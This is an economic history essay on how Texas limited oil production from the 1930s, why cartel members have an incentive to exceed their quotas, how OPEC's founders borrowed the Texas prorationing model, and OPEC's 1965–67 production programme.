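# OPEC production quotas and their origin in Texas prorationing

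## How Texas limited oil production and why producers break quotas

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), founded in 1960, is a group of oil-exporting states that agree on quotas, which are limits on how much oil each member produces. Members accept quotas because oil sells at a higher price when the supply is smaller. From the 1930s, the state of Texas limited how much oil well owners could pump, and OPEC's founders studied this system before they tried to build a similar one among governments.

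Prorationing is the American term for a government's practice of limiting total oil output and dividing the permitted total among fields and wells. Texas came to use market-demand prorationing, which sets the total at the amount buyers will probably take at the current price. The amount a well or field may produce in a given period is called its allowable.

The Texas Railroad Commission ran the system. The state legislature created the commission in 1891 to regulate railroads and extended its authority to oil and gas in 1917. Texas voters elect the three commissioners who head it to six-year terms, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Staff Report on the Railroad Commission of Texas* (1982). The commission issued its first order to prorate oil in 1928, but the crisis that made it a serious regulator of output began in October 1930, when a driller struck oil in East Texas in what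 proved to be the largest field then known.

Under the American "rule of capture", oil belonged to whoever brought it to the surface, even if it had flowed from beneath a neighbour's land, so an owner who waited lost oil to the owner next door. Thousands of small operators drilled as fast as they could during the Depression, and the price fell from $1.10 to 10 cents a barrel, according to the Railroad Commission's timeline, *Railroad Commission Milestones*. In 1931 oil sold for as little as two cents a barrel, while producing it cost about 80 cents, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *The Oil Wars*. Some operators pumped even more to win back some of their money.

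The rush also damaged the field. Oil comes up under natural pressure, and careless pumping wastes that pressure and strands oil underground. Texas thus had two reasons to restrict output, to save oil and to raise its price, and Hamilton (2010), in *Historical Oil Shocks*, finds that both influenced the commission's orders from the start. The engineering case for restriction was good. Texas and Oklahoma fields exploited before regulation were yielding less than a tenth of their peak output within four to six years, whereas later, regulated fields still yielded 50 to 60 percent of their peak after fifteen. But a limit on each well's rate, set by engineers, would have been enough to save oil. Market-demand prorationing usually held wells below such a limit, and the extra restriction served to raise the price.

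### One month's order

An order began with a hearing. Refiners and other buyers of crude oil submitted nominations, stating how much they expected to need in the coming period. In the simplified account in Vafai's *Production Control in the Petroleum Industry* (1971), the commission then adjusted the nominations for oil already in tanks and pipelines, for imports, and for production and stocks in other states. The commission could also require sworn statements about market demand, according to the caption of the 1932 act that authorised the system, printed in the Texas Legislature's *The Laws of Texas, 1931-1933*.

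The commission also had figures from the federal Bureau of Mines, which estimated how much crude oil the country would need and recommended a share for each producing state. By the late 1940s the bureau published these estimates in its *Monthly petroleum forecast* (1948). The recommendations were advisory, and Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior, told the Senate Finance Committee in the hearing *Regulate Shipment of Petroleum and Its Products* (1937) that the states generally followed the bureau's figures but did not feel bound by them.

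The commission set the state total using the nominations and the federal estimate. It permitted as much production as buyers would take at the current price, without announcing a price itself, and so removed the surplus that would have pushed the price down. Hamilton observes that the price in dollars usually stayed the same from month to month and changed only when an identifiable event disturbed it. Vafai objects that this let a regulator and the buyers of oil arrange supply between them, since the commission would not authorise a barrel unless it was sure that somebody would take it.

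The commission then split the state total among fields, and each field's share among its wells, using a standard maximum for each kind of well and well-spacing rules. To bring the wells' combined allowances down to the month's total, it could limit the number of days wells flowed or allow each well only a percentage of its full allowance. Some wells could not produce even that percentage, so the commission had to forecast the shortfall when it set the percentage, according to *Railroad Commission can help to solve overproduction in tandem with other entities*, an industry commentary in World Oil.

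Some wells were exempt from prorationing. The 1932 act barred the commission from restricting "marginal" wells, which produced little oil for their depth. A well that yielded 35 barrels a day from 8,000 feet still counted as marginal. The act also exempted a new field from limits, except those needed to prevent waste, until the field reached 10,000 barrels a day. Later rules gave newly discovered fields generous allowables for their first months or years.

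These exemptions meant deeper cuts for all other wells, as Vafai shows with figures from Lovejoy and Homan's *Economic Aspects of Oil Conservation Regulation* (1967). In one year, the Texas total was 2,828,000 barrels a day, of which exempt wells accounted for 1,248,000. That left 1,580,000 for the wells under prorationing, or about 43 percent of the 3,700,000 that the state estimated they could produce. If Texas had spread the same cut evenly over all its wells, each would have run at about 57 percent of capacity, assuming the exempt wells were already producing all they could.

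The exemptions also made the prorated wells absorb every change in demand. If demand had fallen by a tenth, or about 283,000 barrels a day, the exempt wells would have produced as much as before, while the prorated wells would have lost 18 percent of their allowables.

So the most productive wells bore the cut. In another case that Vafai cites, 17,600 flowing wells could each produce an average of more than a hundred barrels a day. The commission allowed them 21 barrels a day on sixteen days of the month, an average of about 12 barrels a day over the month. Nine hundred marginal wells, pumping at full capacity every day, each produced more than that. The economist M. Adelman called the marginal wells "a liability masquerading as an asset".

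The reason was largely political. The commissioners were elected, and the many small producers had fought prorationing in the courts and at noisy public hearings. Ernest Thompson, who dominated the commission from the 1930s, and his colleagues won them over with exceptions to the rules on well spacing and allowables, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *The Power Years*. The exceptions led to thousands of extra wells that were barely profitable and raised the cost of Texas oil in general.

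A price above the competitive level also encouraged people to look for more oil, and when they found it, the commission had to cut older wells again to make room. Over time, Texas built up a great deal of spare capacity, which is output that producers could start quickly and sustain but were holding back. In Vafai's example, it comes to 2,120,000 barrels a day. Vafai cites an estimate that keeping such capacity idle across the United States cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year. The commission kept holding wells back until March 1972, when it declared a "100 percent allowable", according to the Texas Observer (2008).

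### What made the orders stick

For the first two years Texas could not enforce its limits. When the commission ordered East Texas down to 90,000 barrels a day in April 1931, opponents got a court injunction. That summer a federal judge ruled that Texas law let the commission prevent physical waste but not prop up prices. In August the governor declared martial law and sent 1,100 soldiers, who shut the field down. A new order in September allowed 400,000 barrels a day and no more than 225 from any one well, and the price rose from two cents a barrel to 85 cents. Operators still smuggled out "hot oil", which was oil produced above the allowable, and many of the commission's investigators took bribes to ignore it. In 1932 the courts suspended all 19 of the commission's prorationing orders, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission.

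Texas gained control over the next few years through stronger laws and enforcement. The act of November 1932 gave the commission clear legal power to set the rate of every well in the state, taking market demand into account. Inspection improved as the commission grew from 69 employees in 1930 to 566 in 1939 and hired trained engineers and geologists. Even very small producers faced penalties. In *Flannery v. State* (1935), in the Court of Civil Appeals of Texas, the state and the commission sought penalties from the owner of two wells who had exceeded his limit on eight days in August 1933. Congress banned interstate shipments of hot oil in 1933 and, after the Supreme Court struck down that ban, passed the Connally Hot Oil Act in February 1935. A federal board in the East Texas town of Kilgore then issued shipping permits and worked with the commission to inspect wells, according to the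 National Archives' *Records of the United States Geologic Survey*. Offenders risked a fine of up to $2,000, six months in prison and the loss of the oil (Jasinski, *Connally Hot Oil Act of 1935*, 2010).

The federal help seems to have mattered a good deal. Swanson, an official who had worked in the federal oil administration, told the Senate Finance Committee in 1937 that gasoline made from hot oil had sold for half a cent to a cent a gallon less than legal gasoline, sometimes even less, and had set off price wars across the Middle West. He said gasoline prices recovered each time the government restricted these shipments and fell again whenever the effort broke down. Swanson was defending a programme he had helped to run, but a pattern that repeats as enforcement comes and goes is better evidence than one price rise after one law.

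### Why producers cheat

A producer cheats when it knowingly produces more than its quota while remaining in the agreement. Texas operators had a particular reason to cheat, because oil they left in the ground could drain to a neighbour. But producers have a reason to cheat even when they don't share a reservoir.

If ten producers each pump their quota of 1.0 million barrels a day, and oil sells for $80 a barrel and costs $10 to produce, each earns $70 million a day. Suppose every extra 0.2 million barrels a day lowers the price by $2. A producer that exceeds its quota by that amount lowers the price to $78 and earns $68 on each of 1.2 million barrels, or $81.6 million. It gains $11.6 million a day, while the other nine lose $2 million each, or $18 million in total. The group as a whole is poorer, but the cheat gains because it bears only a tenth of the loss that the lower price causes on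 the original output and keeps all the revenue from its extra barrels.

Every producer can do the same sum. The table shows what happens as more of them act on it.

| Producers cheating | Price per barrel | Daily profit of each cheat | Daily profit of each producer within quota |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $80 | – | $70 million |
| 1 | $78 | $81.6 million | $68 million |
| 5 | $70 | $72 million | $60 million |
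| 9 | $62 | $62.4 million | $52 million |
| 10 | $60 | $60 million | – |

A producer earns more by exceeding its quota, whatever the others do. If nine of the ten producers are cheating, the tenth raises its daily profit from $52 million to $60 million by joining them. Yet when all ten cheat, each earns $10 million a day less than if all had kept their quotas. Economists call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma.

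Whether a producer gains by exceeding its quota depends on its size. If an extra 0.2 million barrels lowers the price by $2, a producer with a quota of 1.0 million barrels loses only $2 million on its existing sales and makes $13.6 million on the extra barrels. A producer with a quota of 7 million would lose $14 million and make the same $13.6 million, so it would do better to stay within its quota. Large producers therefore have more reason to keep an agreement, while small ones have more reason to exceed their quotas and rely on the large producers to keep it.

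An agreement to limit oil production therefore needs a cap on total output, a share of that total for each producer, measurement of what each producer pumps, a penalty for exceeding the share, and some control over producers outside the agreement.

The total limit has to follow demand. If buyers want less than the example's 10 million barrels a day next month, the price will fall even if nobody cheats, so Texas revised its limit every month. Producers also have to accept how the total is divided, and this caused Texas the most trouble. The order of September 1931 gave every well the same ceiling, regardless of how much it could produce or how much land it drained, and operators resisted it. Later exemptions eased the conflict but shifted more of the cuts onto the most productive wells.

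Each producer's barrels have to be counted quickly, because the price alone does not show whether anyone is cheating. A fall of $2 could come from a mild winter. To deter cheating, the penalty has to exceed the gain, which in the example is $11.6 million a day. If a cheating producer has only an even chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed $23.2 million for each day of cheating.

Producers with no court to enforce their quotas can still threaten to retaliate against one another. If the other nine discover the cheat and raise their own output in response, each producer's earnings fall to $60 million a day. A producer that had cheated unnoticed for thirty days would have gained $348 million, and about thirty-five days of retaliation would cancel that gain. If detection took longer, the price war would have to last longer too. Retaliating would also cost each of the nine $8 million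 a day, because they would have earned $68 million a day by keeping to their quotas and tolerating the one cheat.

Outsiders can undo an agreement even if every member keeps it. If an eleventh producer arrives with 2 million barrels a day, the price falls to $60 and the ten earn $50 million each, less than if they had all cheated on one another. They could restore the price to $80 by cutting output to 0.8 million barrels each, and they would then earn $56 million each, while the newcomer sold all its oil at that price. Texas produced 40 percent of American crude oil between 1935 and 1960, according to Hamilton. Other oil states, such as Oklahoma, helped it limit supply by restricting their own wells, and by the time Vafai was writing, the federal government helped by limiting oil imports.

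## How OPEC's founders took up the Texas model

In the 1950s a few American and European companies decided how much oil Venezuela and the Middle East produced and set its price. The governments that owned the oil depended on taxes and royalties tied to that price, and the companies could cut the price without consulting them. Two officials wanted governments to take over these decisions. Juan Pablo Pérez Alfonzo, a lawyer, was Venezuela's oil minister from 1959 to 1963. Abdullah Tariki, a geologist, ran Saudi Arabia's oil office from 1954 and became the country's first oil minister in 1960.

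The best evidence that the two men had Texas in mind was published while they were still promoting their plan. In August 1959, thirteen months before OPEC existed, Fortune magazine, as quoted by the international relations website E-IR, reported that they were urging oil exporters to create "a kind of international Texas Railroad Commission". The new body would keep production in line with demand, divide it among countries and companies, and hold the price near the American level. Crude prices were falling abroad but holding steady in the United States, and Fortune credited the Texas commission with the difference. The comparison with Texas is in Fortune's paraphrase, so the wording may not be the men's own.

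### What the two men knew about Texas

How they learned about the commission is much less certain. Pérez Alfonzo was the minister responsible for oil from 1945 until a military coup in late 1948, which sent him to prison and then into exile, first in the United States and later in Mexico. According to E-IR, which relies on Daniel Yergin's popular history *The Prize* (1991), he closely studied the Texas commission during these years. GEO ExPro's *The Road to OPEC 1960* places the study in Washington and calls an international version of the commission "the germinal idea for OPEC". Martinez, in *OPEC*, adds that Pérez Alfonzo came to admire Clarence Gilmore, a former Texas commissioner.

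None of these accounts names a document that he read or a question that he put to the commission. Martinez says he studied the commission's methods of the 1920s, but Texas didn't pass its market-demand law, the part of the system he later wanted to copy, until 1932. The Venezuelan scholar Tarre de Lara (1988), in *Relaciones petroleras entre Estados Unidos y Venezuela*, quotes an earlier book on his nine years of reading about oil economics in American and Mexican libraries. He very probably came across prorationing in so much reading about American oil.

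Pérez Alfonzo may even have known of Texas prorationing before his exile. After the Second World War, the Texas commission tried and failed to persuade Mexico and Venezuela to coordinate prorationing with it, according to Phenomenal World's *Hot Oil* (2020), which relies on William Childs's history of the commission. If the commission approached Venezuela before the coup, Pérez Alfonzo was the minister in charge of oil at the time.

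David Prindle, a political scientist who wrote a book about the commission, describes a more direct link. In *How the Idea Behind OPEC Started Right Here in Texas*, he told the radio reporter Buchele that Venezuela's oil minister hired the commission's chief engineer, Jack Baumel, to come to Venezuela and then explain the system to the Saudi oil minister. Phenomenal World also reports that former commission engineers advised OPEC, but gives no source. An engineer could have passed on practical knowledge that wasn't available in libraries. But Prindle was speaking in a short interview, and Buchele's story dates the minister's decision to the 1950s, a decade in which Pérez Alfonzo was oil minister only in 1959. A contract or a letter from Baumel would settle whether Venezuela hired him.

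Tariki certainly studied in Texas. He earned a master's degree in geology at the University of Texas in 1947, with a minor in petroleum engineering and a thesis on the geology of Saudi Arabia, according to the biographical file *Abdullah Al‑Turaiki*. The American Association of Petroleum Geologists (AAPG 2020) says he also interned at the Railroad Commission, again without citing a source. In the Wilson Center's archive, which spells his name al-Tariqi, the biographical note to a 1965 speech of his mentions only a year's training in the American oil industry. That year could have included the internship, which is therefore plausible but unproven. Even without it, a student of petroleum engineering in Austin, the state capital, would probably have heard about allowables.

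### Cairo and Baghdad

Cooperation among oil exporters had a second origin, unrelated to Texas. Boué, in *Opec at (More Than) Fifty*, traces it to Manuel Egaña, Venezuela's development minister in 1949. That year world oil output fell by 1.5 percent and Venezuela's by 1.6 percent, while the Middle East's rose by 14.8 percent as the companies opened cheaper fields there. An American banker with links to the oil industry advised Venezuela to protect its sales by cutting taxes. Egaña wanted Middle Eastern governments to raise theirs instead. He had Venezuela's oil laws translated into English and Arabic, sent a mission to the region, and invited its governments to a congress in Caracas, which Tariki attended in 1951.

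Under Egaña's plan, Middle Eastern oil would lose some of its cost advantage if governments there taxed it as heavily as Venezuela did, and no one would have to limit production. Boué supports this account with Egaña's written instructions to the mission, so it is better documented than most of the stories about Texas. Egaña's plan explains why exporters began to work together, while the Texas model explains why Pérez Alfonzo and Tariki also wanted them to control supply.

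Exporters had reason to act in early 1959. In February the companies, led by BP, cut their posted prices, the official prices they used to calculate payments to governments. In March the United States restricted oil imports, which hit Venezuela hard because it sent 40 percent of its exports there. The Arab League held its first Arab Petroleum Congress in Cairo in April, and Pérez Alfonzo attended as an observer.

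In the popular version, the American journalist Wanda Jablonski introduced Pérez Alfonzo to Tariki in her hotel suite. Boué rejects this because Egaña had already introduced them officially at the start of the congress, and an Iranian participant, Manucher Farmanfarmaian, also dismissed Jablonski's role. AAPG says the two men met during Tariki's trips to Venezuela in 1951 and 1956, but Pérez Alfonzo was in exile in both years.

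During the congress they met secretly with participants from Iran, Iraq and Kuwait at a yacht club in Maadi, a suburb of Cairo. Accounts differ on whether Qatar or the United Arab Republic, the union of Egypt and Syria, also took part. Some of those present could not commit their governments. The Iraqi participant represented the Arab League, and Iran had sent no official delegation. The participants signed a "gentlemen's agreement", also known as the Maadi Pact, which recommended a commission where exporters could discuss common problems.

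The other main terms, which E-IR takes from Pierre Terzian's history of OPEC, were that governments should receive 60 percent of oil profits, set up national oil companies, and plan conservation and production at home. The existing price structure should stay in place unless all the parties concerned approved a change. The agreement set no joint limit on output, so it was closer to Egaña's plan than to the Texas system.

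On 9 August 1960 Esso cut its Middle Eastern prices by 10 to 14 cents a barrel, and the other companies followed. Saudi light crude fell to $1.80, its 1949 price. Pérez Alfonzo and Tariki exchanged telegrams within hours. Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela began meeting in Baghdad on 10 September and founded OPEC on the 14th.

Some accounts give other dates. Martinez puts the Cairo meeting in early 1960 and the founding in August. But Boué notes that a trade journal reported on the Cairo talks on 24 April 1959, and the histories by Yergin and Terzian place the Baghdad meeting after the August price cut. The publisher's summary of Rabe's *The Road to OPEC* (1982) gives the founding date as 10 September, the day the meeting opened.

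OPEC's founders introduced the Texas idea cautiously in their first resolution. Members promised to study and draw up a system to stabilise prices by several means, including "the regulation of production", with regard for consuming as well as producing countries. They did not promise to cut output. Pérez Alfonzo and Tariki wanted to go further. Vafai, citing a trade journal of 23 September 1960, reports that they openly called for an "international compact" to prorate oil.

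The word "compact" probably alludes to another American precedent. In 1935 several oil states, which together accounted for about 80 percent of American production, formed the Interstate Oil Compact Commission to coordinate their regulators. This agreement among states resembled OPEC more closely than a single state's commission did. But the American compact disclaimed any purpose of limiting output to fix prices, and it could rely on federal law to stop shipments of hot oil.

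Other OPEC members did not share the two men's enthusiasm for limiting production. The United States did not share it either and, according to Rabe, ignored Venezuelan suggestions that exporting and importing countries control production together. Tariki lost his post in 1962 after a struggle within the Saudi royal family, and Pérez Alfonzo retired the following year. OPEC tried a production programme in 1965 but issued no formal quotas until the 1980s.

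### A world law against hot oil

Arab oil officials went much further in copying the Texas model after the two founders had left office. Vafai quotes from the proceedings of the Sixth Arab Petroleum Congress, which the Arab League held in Baghdad in March 1967. In a paper, R. A. Kamel called conservation and prorationing "an American invention" and argued that exporters should adopt an international version. The proceedings traced the proposed system to the Texas Railroad Commission, the Corporation Commission of Oklahoma, the interstate compact and the federal Bureau of Mines.

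One participant proposed a world counterpart for each part of the American system. An organisation like the Bureau of Mines would estimate world demand. Authorities in each exporting country would divide its share among fields and wells. Importing countries would enforce a worldwide "Hot Oil" law, modelled on the Connally Act of 1935, by refusing any shipment produced above quota.

This scheme depended on importers acting against their own interest. In the earlier example of ten producers, one cheat lowers the price from $80 to $78 a barrel. A country importing 2 million barrels a day would then save $4 million a day by letting the extra oil in. The federal government had been willing to stop hot oil partly because it wanted to rescue American producers from ruinous prices, but Japan and most of Western Europe had few producers to rescue. Most participants in the congress rejected the objection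 that prorationing would hurt consumers, arguing that the United States practised it too. That may have been a fair reply to American criticism, but it gave importers no reason to turn away cheap oil.

Importers would also have needed to know when an exporter had passed its quota, since crude produced above the limit looks the same as crude produced within it. Federal officials in East Texas could compare shipments with the state's production records. But a customs officer in Rotterdam would have needed reliable running production totals from governments that had an incentive to understate them.

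The 1967 congress provides the clearest evidence of copying, but it was not an OPEC meeting, and two of OPEC's five founders, Iran and Venezuela, did not belong to the Arab League. Not every Arab official supported international prorationing, either. Abdulhady Taher, the head of Saudi Arabia's state oil company, suggested instead that companies and exporting countries manage prices together.

Some of the interest in prorationing came from resentment of American policy. A paper at the previous congress, in 1965, had asked the United States to drop its state production limits, import restrictions and special tax allowance for oil, and argued that exporters would otherwise need international prorationing to protect themselves. American restrictions kept the price up inside the United States while leaving foreign producers to compete for the remaining markets.

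### What changed between Texas and OPEC

In Texas, three elected commissioners could limit the output of thousands of producers against their will. OPEC's governing conference gave each country one vote and required unanimous decisions, according to Vafai. Any one country could therefore block an agreement to limit production, including its own.

When quotas require unanimous agreement, a country can gain by holding out for a larger one. Suppose nine of the ten producers in the example accept 1.0 million barrels a day each, but the tenth insists on 1.2 million. To keep the price at $80, the nine would each have to give up about 22,000 barrels a day, at a cost of about $1.6 million a day. If they refuse and the agreement collapses, with everyone producing 1.2 million barrels, each of the nine loses $10 million a day, so they would do better to give in. But every producer can make the same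 demand, and the group cannot satisfy all ten without abandoning the limit. Texas producers lobbied for exemptions, but none had a veto.

Unlike Texas, OPEC also had no inspectors or courts. It had a board of governors to manage its affairs, a secretariat to carry out its decisions and, from 1964, an economic commission to study prices and collect data. The powers Vafai lists for these bodies did not include inspecting a member's oil fields or punishing it for overproducing. Other members could only complain or retaliate by producing more themselves.

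In the 1960s, OPEC governments did not control most of the oil produced in their countries. Foreign companies held long concessions to find, produce and export it. The large international companies still produced about 84 percent of the OPEC area's oil around 1970. They decided how much to take from each country according to their refineries, their contracts with one another and their wish not to depend on a single government. Vafai doubted whether a government that accepted a low quota could make its companies obey it. Companies also operated the wells in Texas, but the regulator there had clear legal power over each well.

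OPEC started with a share of its market comparable to Texas's. Its five founders produced 38 percent of the world's oil in 1960, according to AAPG, and accounted for 90 percent of exports. But Texas had been helped by other states and by import limits. OPEC had no equivalent of either, so it could not restrain outside producers or keep their oil off the world market.

### Saving oil and raising its price

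Pérez Alfonzo wanted to limit production for conservation as well as price. According to a portrait by Rabe that Martinez quotes, he believed that oil was worth more than the market paid for it and that people should save some for later generations. OPEC's founding agreement described petroleum as "a wasting asset", which members had to replace with other assets as they used it up. Pérez Alfonzo had wanted since the 1940s to reduce Venezuela's output and use its oil income to build up other industries.

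Vafai dismisses conservation as a pretext for price control. In most OPEC countries the state owned the whole reservoir, so neighbouring producers did not race to pump the same oil, as they had in Texas, where the race damaged fields. Where two countries shared a field, they could protect it without limiting output to market demand. In 1968, for example, Saudi Arabia and Iran agreed on an offshore boundary, a ban on drilling close to it, and rules against operations that might damage the reservoir.

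He supports the charge with a case from Libya. In the summer of 1970 the Libyan government cut Occidental's production from 800,000 to 485,000 barrels a day and accused companies of ignoring conservation. Occidental then agreed to price increases worth $70 million to the government, and by autumn it had nearly restored its output. Libya then dropped its complaint about waste.

The response to OPEC's own conservation rules also suggests that preventing waste was not its members' main concern. In November 1968 OPEC's conference approved a model regulation on how companies should explore for, produce, store and transport oil. It set no joint limit on production and would have applied whatever the price. By the time Vafai wrote, only Venezuela had fully adopted it.

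Vafai's argument shows that OPEC members did not need quotas to get the most oil out of a reservoir, but it does not fully address Pérez Alfonzo's wish to leave some of that oil for later. A government that owns a whole reservoir may still use it up too quickly.

A government that wanted to save its oil could do so without an international agreement, but it would be expensive. If Venezuela had cut production alone, the oil companies could have pumped more in the Middle East. The price would hardly have risen, and Venezuela would have lost income for years. A joint limit would have raised the price of the oil that members still sold, offsetting some of the income they lost by leaving oil in the ground. Pérez Alfonzo's conservation plan depended on a higher price, even if profit was not his only aim.

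Whether leaving oil in the ground was profitable depended on the period. The posted price of Saudi light crude was the same in 1960 as in 1949, so a barrel left in the ground gained no value in those eleven years, while money invested at 5 percent would have grown by 71 percent. By 1973, however, the price had reached $11.65. A barrel kept from 1960 had gained about 15 percent a year in value, before allowing for inflation and production costs. The later gain supports Pérez Alfonzo's judgement, though exporters caused much of it themselves by raising the price.

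OPEC's members were more candid about their motives than Texas had been. Ernest Thompson, the long-serving Texas commissioner, told a congressional committee in 1957, "We have nothing to do with price," whereas OPEC included price stabilisation in its first resolution.

### How far OPEC succeeded the Texas commission

The historian Ellen Wald argues that OPEC improved on the American system by learning from Texas's early failures as well as its later success. Texas could not control production until the federal government regulated the oil trade between states. The lesson for oil exporters was that they had to control exports as well as production. As proof, Wald cites 1973, when OPEC countries used their power over both to raise prices without the oil companies' agreement.

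The first part of her argument fits what happened in Texas between 1931 and 1935, and the proposal for a world hot-oil law suggests that some Arab officials had drawn the same lesson. The events of 1973 are weaker evidence. OPEC had no formal quotas then, so its members raised the price without the central feature of the Texas system. Texas had also stopped limiting its wells' output in March 1972, which left the United States with little spare capacity to replace lost imports. By 1973 exporting governments had gained power over the oil companies, but they had not shown that they could enforce quotas on one another.

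Colgan (2014), a political scientist, agrees that OPEC's founders modelled it on the Texas Railroad Commission, but he finds no evidence that OPEC has systematically held down its members' output since 1980. The founders may have copied the Texas idea without reproducing its results. Colgan regards OPEC mainly as a political club that brings its members diplomatic benefits.

Boué writes that OPEC "effectively superseded" the Texas commission on the world stage. This is accurate as a description of the oil market, because once Texas had no more production to hold back, it could no longer steady the price by changing its allowables, and the large exporters gained influence. But OPEC inherited none of the commission's legal authority. In that respect it was more like the interstate compact, except that OPEC had no federal government to stop hot oil.

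In February 2026, railroad commissioner Christian's *Before OPEC, there was Texas* recommended a "market-driven" Texas model to Venezuela as an alternative to OPEC's "centralized control". "Market-driven" reasonably describes the Texas Railroad Commission since 1972, but for the previous forty years the commission limited how much oil Texas wells could produce.

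## OPEC's first production programme, 1965 to 1967

OPEC took almost five years to act on its founders' idea of regulating production. Its members disagreed about how fast each of them should grow, and until late 1964 they were pursuing an easier way to earn more from oil, which required no production cuts. The companies paid governments a royalty of 12.5 percent but subtracted it from the tax they owed. OPEC wanted them to treat the royalty as a cost and pay tax on the remaining profit. This was worth about 11 cents to a government on a barrel posted at $1.80, before a discount that the companies obtained in return. The companies and several members settled on these terms in November 1964.

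Ministers spent most of an extraordinary conference in Geneva in April 1965 discussing surplus oil and how to share out a production limit, according to the summaries of OPEC's minutes in NYU Libraries' *Giuliano Garavini collection*. In July they met in Tripoli and adopted Resolution IX.61, which set up the Transitory Production Programme. They blamed falling prices partly on competition among producers with spare capacity, and called for "rational increases in production" in line with world demand.

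### Sharing out the growth

The programme rationed only growth in output. OPEC took an earlier year's output as the baseline, estimated how much demand for its members' oil would rise over the next twelve months, and set the percentage by which each country could increase its output. Saudi Arabia, for example, had produced 50.8 million tonnes in the second half of 1964. With a permitted increase of 12 percent, it could produce 56.9 million in the second half of 1965. In the last three months of the programme's year, each government was supposed to tell its oil companies to limit production so that the year's growth did not exceed the permitted figure.

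OPEC planned to raise production by 1.27 million barrels a day in the twelve months from July 1965. Iran was to get 304,000 of the increase, Saudi Arabia 254,000 and Libya 210,000. Venezuela produced more than any other member and had argued longest for restraint, but its share was only 115,000.

OPEC rationed growth in production, and so avoided the quarrel seen in Texas, where every new field meant a cut for older wells. As long as demand was rising, OPEC could share out barrels that nobody was producing yet. In the spring and summer of 1965, it even denied that it was trying to control its members' total production.

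But the instruction to the companies came very late in the year. Suppose a country's output may grow by 20 percent for the year but runs 30 percent above the baseline for nine months. To meet the limit, output has to fall to 10 percent below the baseline in the last quarter. The companies would have to cut their current output by almost a third at once. Texas revised its limits every month, so it could correct an error long before it grew so large.

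### Planned and actual growth

Vafai compares the programme's first six months, July to December 1965, with the same months of 1964.

| Country | Output, July–December 1964 (million tonnes) | Permitted growth | Actual growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Venezuela | 89.8 | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| Kuwait | 58.1 | 6.5% | −0.8% |
| Saudi Arabia | 50.8 | 12% | 5.9% |
| Iran | 43.6 | 17.5% | 15.5% |
| Iraq | 31.4 | 10% | 3.7% |
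| Libya | 23.3 | 20% | 30% |
| Indonesia | 12.6 | 10% | −2.5% |
| Qatar | 5.2 | 32% | 1.6% |
| All OPEC | 314.6 | 10% | 6.1% |

Only Libya exceeded its limit, by about 2.3 million tonnes. The other seven countries together fell about 14 million tonnes short of theirs.

Staying within a limit shows restraint only if the country would otherwise have produced more. OPEC did not say how it chose the percentages, but a trade journal that Vafai cites reported that most of them came from forecasts the oil companies had given to the governments. If so, OPEC was approving roughly what the companies already planned. When the companies took less oil than they had forecast, seven of the eight limits had no effect, and the eighth country ignored its limit.

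OPEC's members did not regard the shortfall as a success either. At their conference in April 1966 they complained of "unsatisfactory" growth in certain countries, denied that a lack of buyers could explain it, and accused the companies of manipulating production. They said all members would support the countries concerned if growth did not improve during 1966. They treated the percentages more as amounts the companies owed them than as ceilings. In *Memorandum From the Director of the Office of Fuels and Energy*, Oliver told a State Department colleague that the exporters were probably using OPEC as a "bogey man" to pressure the companies.

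They had reason to worry about lost sales because OPEC had no monopoly. Vafai argues that if its members' output grew more slowly than world demand, the companies must have been getting the difference elsewhere. In December 1965 the conference discussed how producers outside OPEC, such as Abu Dhabi and Nigeria, would affect the programme. A barrel that a company bought there instead of in Kuwait reduced Kuwait's income without raising the price. The six-month figures do not show how much of the shortfall went to producers outside OPEC, and some of it may reflect forecasts that were too high.

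The programme also did not raise the price. Zycher lists world crude at $1.80 a barrel every year from 1965 to 1970, while inflation reduced the purchasing power of that amount by about 18 percent. Since $1.80 was also the posted price of Saudi light crude, the series probably leaves out the discounts that companies gave buyers, and the real price may have fallen further.

### Who decided how much to pump

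A government could order a company to produce less, but it had no good way to make it produce more. In Saudi Arabia the producer was Aramco, owned by four American oil companies. The owners set Aramco's output through "off-take" agreements on how much oil each would collect, and these amounts did not have to match their shares in the company. The agreements did not oblige them to reach OPEC's 12 percent target.

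The owners of such concessions also had reasons for their choices that no OPEC formula could accommodate. They took less oil from countries that charged them more, such as Venezuela. They had to keep their shipments to the United States within its import quotas, and the American companies among them had to avoid an obvious breach of antitrust law. OPEC based its limits on the companies' forecasts, and so adopted the results of these choices as its own plan.

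Libya had attracted many independents, smaller companies that competed with the large international "majors". For several years the independents paid Libyan tax on the market price of their oil, while the majors paid on the higher posted price. According to Sampson, the independents' rapid expansion alarmed the majors. A major with concessions in several countries might limit production in one to protect prices in the others. An independent that relied on its Libyan wells had much less reason to do so. In its report to the Tripoli conference, OPEC's Economic Commission attributed weak Libyan prices to the independents.

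### Why Libya refused

The Libyan government, like the companies, had little enthusiasm for restraining production. Its oil minister, Fuad al-Kabazi, addressed the Tripoli conference that adopted the programme, but the following month a trade journal quoted him as saying of Libya that "there is no production limit, none imposed, and we never accepted one".

In July the ministers had resolved to submit the programme to their governments for approval. Libya could therefore support the resolution, as OPEC's unanimity rule required, and still withhold its consent to a limit. This may explain why al-Kabazi seems to have disowned his own vote. If Libya never accepted a limit, its extra output was not strictly cheating.

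Libya, which had become an oil producer only in the late 1950s, objected to limits based on past output. If OPEC had allowed every country the same 10 percent increase, Venezuela could have added 9 million tonnes in the second half of 1965 and Libya only 2.3 million. OPEC tried to make up for this by allowing Libya 20 percent, but al-Kabazi said his country would go on expanding until its production reached maturity. Libya produced 7 percent of OPEC's output in late 1964 but accounted for 36 percent of the group's growth over the next year, partly because it cut its prices.

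To win over such a country, the older producers would have had to give it far more than its proportional share of new demand. Texas made a similar concession when it exempted new fields, but its commission could force the owners of older wells to produce less. In OPEC, Kuwait or Venezuela would have had to agree to do so. Libya did slow down once its output approached that of the larger producers, so it may have objected more to its starting point than to limits themselves. But by then Abu Dhabi, which first exported oil in 1962, and Algeria had joined OPEC, and Vafai expected both to resist limits for the same reason.

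### Iran and Venezuela

Even the founding members wanted different things from the programme. Iran pressed its companies for as much output as possible, while Venezuela limited its own production and wanted others to do the same. A total low enough to satisfy Venezuela would have prevented the growth Iran was counting on.

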